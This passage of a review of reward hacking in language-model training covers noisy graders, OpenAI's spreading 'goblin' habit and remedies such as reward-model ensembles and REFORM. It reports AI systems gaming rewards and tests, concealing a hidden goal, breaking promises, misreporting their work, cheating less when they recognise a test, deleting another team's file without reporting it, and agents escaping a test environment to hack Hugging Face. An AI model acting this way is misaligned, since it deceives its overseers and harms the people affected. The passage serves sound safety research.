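In September 2026, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues reported in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* that training on an unreliable grader often goes well, despite the danger of errors in the score. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical, legal and financial tasks. A language model applied the grading rubrics, and twelve different models served in that role. Three expensive models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, then judged the trained policies.

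A cheap open grader, Gemma 4 26B, produced policies that scored on average 1 point out of 100 below the best available choice. It captured 95% of the possible improvement, and its grading cost 98.8% less than the reference judges' would have. The researchers chose it after seeing the results, so these figures somewhat overstate its performance. The training used no effective KL penalty, so a KL limit can't explain why it worked.

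A grader's agreement with the reference judges only loosely predicted how well training with it worked. Plesner and colleagues measured agreement by F1, which is 1 when the grader and the judges mark exactly the same criteria as met. On the hard medical questions, LFM2 24B had an F1 of 0.54, and the smallest policy trained with it finished well below its untrained level, as the low agreement would suggest. But Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B gave different results even though both had an F1 of about 0.76. Gemma was among the best graders, while the 8-billion-parameter policy trained with Qwen3 8B, the same model it had started from, finished below its untrained level.

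One possible explanation is that random errors are harmless and systematic ones are not. Suppose a grader accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones, purely by chance. A right answer then earns 0.8 on average and a wrong one 0.2. The gap is 0.6 instead of 1, but it still points the right way, so the policy should learn the same thing more slowly. In general the gap is

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

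and learning should work as long as J is above zero. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, found that policies often tolerate a lot of random error. In one study, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500 although the researchers had reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions. With correct rewards it reached 75.9%.

One exception is Llama-3.1-8B, which collapsed when the same study reversed 30% of the rewards, even though J was still 0.4. Training may also be less tolerant of errors than it looks. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), an earlier study by some of Plesner's team, added random errors to tests of computer programs. The policy's best score was 0.892 when both error rates were 5%, and still 0.781 when both were 50%, which left the verdicts with no information about correctness. The policy can't have reached 0.781 by learning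 which programs were right, so only the part of a score above 0.781 measures how well training withstands errors. Taking the highest score from each run also favours lucky fluctuations.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested how systematic checker errors affect training. They trained small models to add and subtract decimals, and deliberately introduced errors into a perfect checker. Because they had the correct answers, they could track true accuracy throughout. When the checker rejected correct answers in a certain format, the policy dropped the format and then learned normally. When the checker accepted answers that were merely close, almost every answer passed by about step 50, and the policy stopped improving.

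Some checkers accepted any answer containing a particular word. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, accuracy reached 85.6% with the perfect checker, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly", and 0.6% when it was "python". Models that learned to open with "Certainly" still did mostly correct arithmetic, while models that learned to mention Python wrote imitation code and then gave an arbitrary number. The checker's error rate at the start of training did not predict which outcome would follow, and a checker with a very low initial error rate could still cause accuracy to collapse.

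Egashira and colleagues found that the damage depended on how often the policy already used the trigger and how much reward the trigger brought, as the formula for the optimal policy predicts. A trigger that the policy never writes can't spread, and one that earned a false reward only half the time did not spread either.

The distinction between random and systematic errors therefore explains a good deal, but not Plesner and colleagues' results. Their graders were language models, whose mistakes surely depend on what the answer says, and most of the policies still improved. Whether the policy can find an error and gain reward from it during the run matters more than whether the error is systematic. Their rewards probably made this harder. Each reward combined many separate verdicts and could not exceed 1, so a mistake on one criterion raised the reward only slightly, and heavy tails were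 impossible. The policy graded by its own starting model failed, which would fit this explanation if a model tends to produce the kinds of answer it overrates, but Plesner and colleagues did not investigate the cause.

Tolerance of random errors helps little with a learned reward model, because the model gives the same text the same score every time. Its errors are therefore systematic, even if they began as random mistakes by raters. Many of those mistakes cancel out during fitting, but the rest become fixed errors in the scores, which a policy can find by trial and error.

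Plesner and colleagues also do not show that their policies avoided exploiting the graders' weaknesses. They had no human ground truth, apart from two experts who checked 50 of Claude's verdicts and found no errors, and they did not run a dedicated test for reward hacking. If the reference judges shared a training grader's weaknesses, a policy that exploited them would have looked successful. The runs also lasted only about 100 steps. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, five of ten runs against the same judge collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted. The policies settled on these answers within about 170 steps. Steps in the two studies are not directly comparable, but a grader that looks safe after one short run could still fail in a longer run, or in a repeat with a different random seed.

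## How a rewarded quirk spreads through a trained model

What a policy learns from a flawed reward can also affect answers that the reward never scored. A trained policy uses the same weights for every prompt, so an update meant for one kind of request can alter the answers to another. The formula for the optimal policy doesn't capture this effect because it treats each prompt separately, so a reward that applies only to some prompts changes only the answers to those prompts.

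### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a harmless case in detail. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began checking for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%, but the increases didn't seem especially alarming at the time.

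The creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, so OpenAI looked at where they appeared. Many were in conversations with users who had chosen "Nerdy", an optional ChatGPT personality whose system prompt asked for a playful and enthusiastic mentor. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", which makes the word about 78 times as frequent per response with Nerdy as without it.

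The prompt itself could explain some of this, since it asked for playful language. To look for a cause in training, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that contained neither word. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the audited datasets, it tended to score the answers with creatures higher. OpenAI doesn't explain how it computed this reward, but it probably used a trained model. The error closely resembles the one in Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiments, where reward models scored jargon too highly. Playful answers presumably mention odd creatures more often than dull ones do, and the reward came to give higher scores for the creatures themselves.

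OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. Yet as training made creature words more common with the prompt, they also became more common without it, by nearly the same proportion. If the share of answers with a goblin rose from 1 in 100 to 5 in 100 with the prompt, it might rise from 1 in 10,000 to 5 in 10,000 without it. The increase without the prompt is tiny in absolute terms, but it affects nearly all of ChatGPT's users.

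Supervised fine-tuning then reinforced the habit, because developers often reuse a model's own answers as training examples. Once the reward had made creature words more common, some of the reused answers contained them, and fine-tuning on those answers made a model more likely to write such words even where no reward favoured them. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

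OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and creature mentions in GPT-5.4's answers fell. It also removed the faulty reward from training and filtered creature words out of the training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. Employees noticed as soon as they tested it in Codex, and the company added an instruction to Codex's prompt, which suppresses the habit in that product without changing the model's weights. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which bans mentioning these and other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request.

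The evidence that the Nerdy reward encouraged the habit is fairly strong. It is less clear how the habit spread, because OpenAI has not published a training run without the reward, or one without the reused answers. Shared weights and reused answers could each account for much of the spread.

The goblins were also unusually easy to find, because a rare word is easy to count. If a reward made answers slightly more flattering or slightly too confident, that change could spread in the same way, but a word search would not reveal it. OpenAI's tests before the GPT-4o update missed this kind of change.

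### A model trained to please reward models

The goblin habit was a single behaviour that spread to more and more contexts. A policy might also learn a more general lesson, that doing whatever graders favour leads to higher reward. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic and their collaborators deliberately built such a model to test whether auditors could uncover a hidden goal.

Researchers first taught a model about errors that reward models make, then trained it to exploit some of them. On new kinds of prompts, the model did whatever it had learned that reward models rate highly, including things its training had never rewarded. The rewarded and unrewarded behaviours were connected only by what the model had been taught, which was that reward models rate both highly.

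The model also concealed what it was doing. Four teams investigated it without knowing its objective, and three of them identified it. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, have since released a copy of the model and its training data so others can test auditing methods on it.

This would be a problem for a developer who repairs a reward model one bias at a time. Training the policy to stop the exploits the developer has noticed would leave the others in place, and the policy might learn new ones from any text about reward models. But the experiment shows only that a language model can acquire such a goal. The researchers supplied the list of errors and rewarded the model for exploiting them, which no developer would do on purpose.

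A later experiment at Anthropic came closer to ordinary training. Researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks from the company's real training. The model learned to cheat, and its misaligned behaviour began to increase on all six tests at about the point where cheating succeeded in more than 2% of attempts. The reward came from automatic checks rather than a model of human preference, and the documents gave the model a head start in learning to cheat.

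### Does the policy follow its grader?

In July 2026, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, published a way to measure this tendency in models not built to have it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. A grader can be a reward model, a test suite or a system that monitors the model after release. The experiments dealt with beliefs about automatic code graders, so the results concern graders in general, not only models of human preference.

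Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking. A model can learn one narrow trick, such as always skipping difficult tests, without representing a grader. A reward-seeking model can also behave well, provided it predicts that good behaviour will earn reward. Reward-seeking is therefore hard to measure: when the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that follows the grader gives the same answers as one that follows the developers.

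Researchers can tell the two apart when the grader rewards something other than what the user wants. A user asked a late training version of OpenAI's o3 for a random odd number, while a stray block of data in the prompt showed that a grader rewarded even ones. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4. But a capable model may recognise such a prompt as a test and choose whatever it thinks the testers want, so Højmark and colleagues changed the model's beliefs through training instead.

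They used matters of coding style on which there is no right answer, such as whether to build a list with a loop or with a compact expression called a comprehension. For each experiment they fine-tuned two copies of the same model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards comprehensions and users prefer loops. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are reversed. The documents describe only what each party likes and never show a model acting on it, since the copies might otherwise simply imitate the behaviour. Both copies then write code, and *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same researchers, defines the result as

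grader gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader likes them − rate of comprehensions when users like them

If one copy uses comprehensions 70% of the time and the other 30%, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. The gap is zero for a model that ignores both the grader and users, and negative for one that favours users.

The opposing preference is needed to rule out the possibility that a model shifts toward comprehensions to please its users. In early trials without it, models often inferred that if one party liked comprehensions, the others probably did too.

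Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a training run of o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They compared the grader with users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law, and compared those three with one another. For these comparisons, they fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks. From the earliest checkpoint to the latest, the grader's average advantage over all three grew. The gaps among the other three changed comparatively little, which suggests that the grader's growing advantage was not simply due to later checkpoints absorbing the documents better. The rise was clear on simple Python problems and on a task about keeping promises, but mixed on two other sets of tasks that the researchers examined closely.

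The promise task tested behavior more serious than coding style. The model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then finds that it can't complete its work without the tool. One copy of the model learned from its documents that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. At the earliest checkpoint, the first copy broke its promise 40% of the time and the second 24%. At the latest checkpoint, the rates were 87% and 9%, so the difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A second task, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed the same pattern.

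The latest checkpoint already broke the promise about 87% of the time before it saw any of the documents, so learning that its grader wanted the task finished made little difference. The large effect was in the copy that thought its grader wanted honesty, where the rate fell to 9%. The simplest reading is that, after a long run of being rewarded for finished tasks, the model already behaved as though finishing the task was what counted. Its honesty in the other condition was no more reassuring, because it appeared when the model thought its grader would reward honesty.

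Højmark and colleagues tested the method on models whose leanings they knew. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On simple Python problems, the method correctly identified the favoured party for all three. On the other three sets of tasks, it failed for the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader. They attribute the failure to weak training of that version, which is plausible because the original model already favoured the grader.

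The experiments also included two models that another organisation, Redwood Research, had trained on programming tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. This training increased the average gap from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model. None of the documents mentioned editing tests, so the models had apparently learned something broader than that specific cheat, though the effect was small in Kimi.

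The trend over training comes from a single run of one model family, and its checkpoints had no safety training, so the figures do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The tasks were mostly short. The researchers had to adjust the documents and the training recipe substantially before the method worked reliably. If another model showed no gap, they could not easily tell whether it ignored its grader or had failed to learn what the documents said. The method might not work at all on models that are better at noticing implanted beliefs.

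Still, Højmark and colleagues collect other evidence that supports the same conclusion. Anthropic found internal signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, in cases where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of a grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training, so at least part of the reward depended on that representation.

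A reward-seeking policy would be harder to correct than the policies in Gao and colleagues' experiments, which over-optimised one fixed score. Replacing a flawed reward model would change its behaviour, but it would still seek whatever the new one rewards. If developers penalise a bad behaviour, the policy may learn only that graders check for it in that setting.

### Do the newest models cheat less?

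On 1 December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. One of the tests measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, and the tracker lists results for 20 models. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. News outlets soon reported that the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models cheat far less than their rivals. Some of the figures below come from one of these reports, by the Ukrainian site InternetUA, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

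| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The differences between the top and bottom of the table are far too large to be luck. Small differences mean much less, because a single scenario in which a model always cheats adds 4 points to its average. The low figures show that a capable model need not cheat often on tasks like these. Google's two newer models cheated much less than Gemini 3.8 Flash, but they may also differ from it in size and purpose, not only age.

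Gray Swan uses "reward hacking" broadly. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, the term covers tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it. This is bad behaviour, but the agent wasn't obviously exploiting a flaw in a score. The test is therefore useful for seeing how agents behave, but it gives only indirect evidence of what they learned from their rewards.

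OpenAI's own figures also suggest progress. Its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra reports a simulation of more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, in which the model received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But GPT-5.6 Sol was a weak baseline, since METR, an independent evaluator, had recorded a higher rate of detected cheating for it than for any other public model tested in the same setup. OpenAI attributes the improvement to changes throughout training, from the pretraining data to the grading during reinforcement learning, so we can't tell how much of it came from better rewards.

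Other tests give very different rates. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) offers agents shortcuts such as skipping a check or tampering with an evaluation function. Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a DeepSeek reasoning model. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five leading models the UK's AI Security Institute tested on cybersecurity tasks in July 2026 cheated, and that most of them would not admit it when asked. That same month, according to InternetUA, a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, in search of the answers to a cybersecurity test.

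A low rate of cheating is also only as reliable as the method used to detect it. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, points out that researchers usually rely on people or language models, both of which can be unreliable. His benchmark instead plants loopholes in programming tasks, designed so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. This makes the count more trustworthy, though presumably only for the planted loopholes.

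Another problem is that one of Anthropic's newest models may take fewer shortcuts when told it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a quick experiment that its author calls very tentative. peralice gave models a task designed to tempt them into a shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut 34% of the time, but only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%.

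On a wider set of tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%, although the two had identical scores in Gray Swan's test. In some of the runs marked as cheating, the model had misreported numbers in its own code, and the differences mattered. At first peralice thought these were grader errors, because the model's account of its work sounded honest. An evaluator who relied on that account would have counted the runs as clean.

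If a model cheats less when it recognises a test, its test results understate how often it cheats elsewhere. Anthropic's measurements suggest that such recognition is common. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, where internal signs in 43% of audit transcripts indicated that the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects, reasonably, that the card gives little idea of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, report that evaluation awareness had already influenced the results of alignment tests by March 2026.

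A test of reward hacking is also a grader, so a reward-seeking model that recognises the test has a strong incentive not to cheat. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private, which stops developers from training on them, but a model could still guess that it is being tested. A score of 0.8% is encouraging about behaviour in situations like the test, but it doesn't show whether the model avoids cheating because its developers would object or because it expects the test to penalise it.

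Agents may behave differently when they work in groups. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents, which could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a cheat that had been accepted. Most also copied a cheat labelled as rejected. The habit carried over to new problems, much as the goblins carried over to new prompts. On a fresh task with an empty record, 70% of agents cheated if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had seen only an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. How often an agent cheats alone is therefore a poor guide to how often it will cheat once a teammate has found a shortcut.

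## Ways to stop a model from exploiting errors in the score

A KL limit keeps the policy closer to its starting point but doesn't correct the score. To improve the score itself, developers can combine several reward models, update the reward model as the policy changes, look for its mistakes before policy training begins, or train it on more information than a choice between two answers. Nearly all of these remedies target errors on unfamiliar answers rather than preferences that raters share, such as liking answers that agree with them.

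### Several reward models instead of one

Suppose a developer trains several reward models on the same comparisons and changes only the random numbers used in training. The models should agree about familiar answers but may disagree about strange ones, so disagreement is a warning that a score may be unreliable. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three ways of turning such a group, called an ensemble, into one reward. They took the mean of the scores, took the lowest score, or penalised disagreement by using

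mean score − λ × variance of the scores

where λ sets the size of the penalty. With three reward models and λ = 0.5, the rules treat two answers as follows.

| Answer | Three scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5, 2, 2.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.92 |
| B | 7, 1, 1 | 3 | 1 | −1 |

The mean ranks B higher, although only one of the three models gives it a high score. The other two rules rank A higher. But the penalty applies regardless of which model is wrong, so an excellent answer with scores of 7, 7 and 1 would also lose 4 points because one model scores it too low.

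Coste and colleagues used ensembles of five reward models and, like Gao and colleagues, a larger reward model as the gold standard. In some runs they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among raters. They selected the best of up to 12,500 answers to each prompt. With flipped labels, selecting by the mean score still led to over-optimisation, but using the lowest score or the disagreement penalty did not. The ensembles' final gold scores were up to about 30% higher than a single reward model's with clean labels, and up to about 75% higher with flipped ones. These percentages are hard to interpret because the reward's zero point is a convention, but it is still useful to know that quality did not fall with the lowest score or the disagreement penalty.

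Over-optimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Under PPO, the ensemble's two cautious rules reduced it, but stopped it only when combined with a small KL penalty (coefficient 0.01). A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times stronger (0.2), which noticeably lowered the final gold score.

The main weakness of this design is that the five reward models shared the same pretrained base and the same comparisons, and differed only in the starting weights of the last layer and the order of the training data. If the base model's hidden states barely separate a confident true claim from a confident false one, all five models will have trouble scoring the same answers. Christian and colleagues' experiments with "Love" and "Freedom" showed that a base model's biases can persist after training on tens of thousands of comparisons. If all three models in the example had overrated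 B, with scores of 6.5, 7 and 7.5, every rule would have chosen it.

Suppose that quality and a single reward model's error each have a variance of 1, and that all the models share half of that error variance. Averaging five models lowers the error variance to 0.5 + 0.5/5 = 0.6, and adding more models can't lower it below 0.5. By the formula for regressional Goodhart, the share of a high score that reflects real quality rises from 50% with one model to about 63% with five, and can't exceed 67% with any number of models.

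Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues concluded the same year that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it (*Helping or Herding? Reward Model Ensembles Mitigate but do not Eliminate Reward Hacking*). Reward models with different pretrained bases should share fewer errors, though they would still all learn the raters' tastes. Ensembles also take more memory and computation during training, as *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) points out. Coste and colleagues argue that fine-tuning several copies of a model takes little computation compared with pretraining a larger one.

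### When caution costs too much

In a more recent comparison, ensembles did worse than training with no safeguard. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) argue that the usual kind of pessimism can be too cautious and propose a different kind.

The standard method, distributionally robust optimisation, considers every reward function within a certain distance of the learned one and trains the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. If the errors across all answers to a prompt can add up to at most δ, this means maximising

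average score − δ × probability of the most likely answer

The penalty is the same whichever answer is most likely, so it pushes the policy to spread its probability evenly across answers, even when there is good reason for the reward model to score one answer higher.

Wang, Liu and Blanchet instead minimise the worst-case regret, which is the gap between the policy's expected reward and the best policy's under the same reward function. Suppose the reward model scores two answers 1 and 0, and its errors on them total at most 2. The standard method gives each answer a probability of 0.5, while minimising worst-case regret gives the first answer 0.75. If the first answer is really worth 3 and the second 0, the best policy gets 3 and this one gets 2.25. If the first is really worth 1 and the second 2, the best policy gets 2 and this one gets 1.25. The regret is 0.75 in both cases, whereas with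 an even split it could reach 1.5.

This problem can't be solved exactly because a language model has far too many possible answers, so the practical version adds a bonus to the rewards that GRPO uses. The bonus is largest for sampled answers that score well but have low probability under the policy. The assumed error δ grows as the policy moves away from its starting point, since the scores probably become less reliable. The method needs no extra reward models and very little computation.

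The researchers trained a policy with 0.5 billion parameters on prompts from Anthropic's preference data, using a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the gold standard. The table shows the highest gold score each method reached and the proxy score at the same point. Both scores are gains over the starting policy, averaged over five runs.

| Training method | Peak gold gain | Proxy gain at that point |
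|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 |
| Ensemble, mean | 0.94 | 2.55 |
| Ensemble, disagreement penalty | 1.00 | 2.66 |
| Worst-case reward (standard method) | 0.79 | 2.55 |
| Worst-case regret, simpler version | 1.17 | 2.42 |
| Worst-case regret, full version | 1.43 | 2.53 |

The full version beat GRPO by about 13%, but the simpler version, which gives the whole bonus to one sampled answer, did slightly worse than GRPO. The researchers also used a gold reward model to set the initial δ and tune the other settings. A developer would need some other trusted judge for this. They would also need one to decide when to stop training, because gold scores under all the methods could still fall once the policy had moved too far.

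The poor results for ensembles don't necessarily contradict Coste and colleagues, who mostly compared final scores after long training. This table compares peak scores, so it doesn't show whether an ensemble prevents a later decline. A developer who can measure true quality often enough to stop training at the peak has less need for an ensemble.

Wang, Liu and Blanchet also prove that if the reward model ranks every answer correctly, minimising regret earns at least as much true reward as the standard method. The proof doesn't cover incorrect rankings, which are where a policy does the most damage. In those cases, the even split that looked too cautious may be safer.

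### New comparisons as the policy changes

Collecting new comparisons deals more directly with the change in the policy's answers than pessimism does, since pessimism relies on comparisons the developer already has. The developer samples pairs of answers from the latest policy, has raters compare them, refits the reward model, trains the policy again, and repeats. The 2024 review *RLHF Deciphered* explains that the starting policy's answers tend to have low rewards, so a reward model trained only on them can become miscalibrated at higher rewards. It describes repeated refitting as effective but expensive and slow.

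In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran the RLHF cycle four times with a policy of 410 million parameters. In each round, they used a gold model with 7 billion parameters to label pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts, then trained a much smaller reward model on those labels. In the first round, policies that moved more than about 200 nats from their starting point had negative gold scores. By the fourth round, policies that were reset to their starting point each round still had positive gold scores at that distance.

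The researchers tried several ways to handle the comparisons from earlier rounds. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best, though it also gave the last reward model four times as much data as the first. Training only on the newest comparisons worked less well but still prevented the collapse. Since each reward model then had no more data than the first, at least part of the benefit must come from judging the policy's current answers.

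The policy's starting point in each round also mattered. Restarting from the supervised model was the most reliable choice, although it discards what the policy learned in the previous round. When the policy continued from where it had stopped, it over-optimised again in the second round and never recovered, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Policies that started partway between the old and new weights improved steadily, but this could not rescue the runs that had gone most wrong. A better reward model can therefore fail to help once a policy has collapsed onto a few kinds of answer, because the policy no longer produces the alternatives that training would need to reward.

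Gains levelled off after about three rounds of refitting the reward model, and a little over-optimisation remained after the fourth in every setting. Gao and colleagues' formula in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* predicted these diminishing returns, but it assumes that each round continues from the last, whereas Wolf and colleagues got their best results by restarting. The paper also notes that refitting does not reduce regressional Goodhart, because a new reward model makes random errors too.

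A gold model can label a thousand pairs almost instantly, and its criteria never change. People label more slowly, and Ziegler and colleagues found that human labels are harder to check when they are needed quickly.

### Updating the reward model without new labels

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the danger of keeping a reward model fixed. In its example, the reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The policy learned to get extra reward by apologising, and kept doing so until training collapsed.

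The R2M method adjusts the reward model at every training step without new human judgements. An ordinary reward model receives only the text of an answer. R2M also gives it the policy's last-layer hidden states, which change as the policy learns. A small added network extracts the useful parts of these states and combines them with the reward model's own summary of the text, giving them more weight as training goes on. After each policy update, R2M pairs the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt as a new comparison, then trains the small network and the final scoring layer on these pairs. The rest of the reward model stays frozen, which keeps computation low.

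These new comparisons come from the reward model's own scores, so they can repeat its errors. If it overrates apologies, the highest-scoring answer will probably contain one, and R2M will label that answer as preferred. The hidden states could help only if they contain information that the text alone does not. Huang and colleagues found some evidence that the hidden states contain relevant information. They sorted a set of answers by hand into exploitative and normal ones and compared the policy's hidden states. The average similarity was 0.67 between two exploitative answers, 0.75 between two normal ones, and 0.45 between one of each. However, R2M does not use these labels, so it is not guaranteed to learn to lower the scores of exploitative answers.

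The method still did well in tests. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy using RLOO, a relative of GRPO that compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers in its group. The next table gives the policy's length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Reward model used with RLOO | AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
|---|---|
| Fixed | 28.4% |
| Only the scoring layer updated | 31.0% |
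| R2M | 34.5% |
| R2M with random noise in place of the hidden states | 25.4% |
| R2M without the loss on comparisons | 31.5% |

The result with random noise shows that the hidden states matter. R2M also raised the reward model's accuracy on held-out preference pairs from 72.3% to 78.6%, a large gain for a method that adds no labels.

The last row suggests another reason for the improvement. R2M has an additional loss term that widens the gaps between scores in a group, and this term produced about half of the total gain even without the loss on comparisons. Given Razin and colleagues' results on reward variance, some of R2M's advantage may come from a clearer signal rather than a more accurate one. R2M also let the policy move further from its starting point than ordinary training did. Win rates still rose, but the judges were language models, and the researchers did not compare R2M with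 refitting on fresh human judgements. That comparison would show how much performance is lost by not collecting new labels.

### Searching for mistakes before training

A developer could also try to find the reward model's errors before the policy exploits them. Rewriting answers to strengthen a chosen feature, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did, finds only the weaknesses that someone thought to test. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) presents a method called REFORM, which uses the reward model's own scores to guide the search.

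REFORM starts with the 5% of training pairs that the reward model ranks most confidently, because earlier work suggested that such pairs strongly influence what the model learns. For each pair, REFORM generates a new version of the preferred answer. A policy trained to give good answers proposes the most likely next tokens, and REFORM picks among them to make the score as low as possible while keeping the text reasonably fluent. This should produce a good answer with a low score. To produce a bad answer with a high score, REFORM uses a policy trained on flipped preferences and picks tokens that raise the score.

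REFORM then keeps the cases in which the reward model ranks two answers in the wrong order. In one case, a generated refusal to help with a cyberattack on a bank, written in garbled and strangely capitalised text, scored −1.2, while an answer explaining how to carry out the attack scored 2.1. REFORM adds such pairs to the training data with the intended label and trains a new reward model from scratch.

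Pathmanathan and Huang tested REFORM on two public datasets about helpfulness and safety, adding about 10% more training pairs to each. To test robustness, they had another language model pad the answers in the test set with unnecessary words, capitalise or repeat harmful words, or misspell them. In one case, padding lowered a preferred answer's score from 4.6 to −15.4 under the original reward model. On average, the retrained model's accuracy fell less under these changes than the original's did, and less than that of a competing method that used about seven times as much training data. Capitalisation was an exception, where REFORM did slightly worse.

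Accuracy on ordinary pairs fell slightly, from 63.3% to 62.7% on Anthropic's data and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the safety dataset BeaverTails. With only 512 test pairs from each, drops this small could easily be due to chance. The retraining takes a lot of compute, but a quicker alternative, fine-tuning the existing reward model on the new pairs alone, reduced its accuracy on BeaverTails to 51.5%, barely better than guessing.

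They also used the new reward model to train policies and to choose the best of 16 answers. A language-model judge rated the results as slightly less harmful than those from the original reward model, with little change in readability. This is evidence that the extra robustness did not make the reward model less useful for ordinary training.

REFORM has two limits that more computation would not easily remove. First, it assumes that the policy used to write good answers does write good ones. No person checked the new labels, though Pathmanathan and Huang suggest collecting human judgements of the generated pairs. A rater might reasonably mark down a garbled refusal, even if it is better than instructions for an attack. Second, the search covers only the kinds of text that the two policies are likely to write, and a policy under long reinforcement learning may produce quite different text.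 Pathmanathan and Huang do not claim that REFORM makes a reward model robust in general.

### Written criticism instead of a choice

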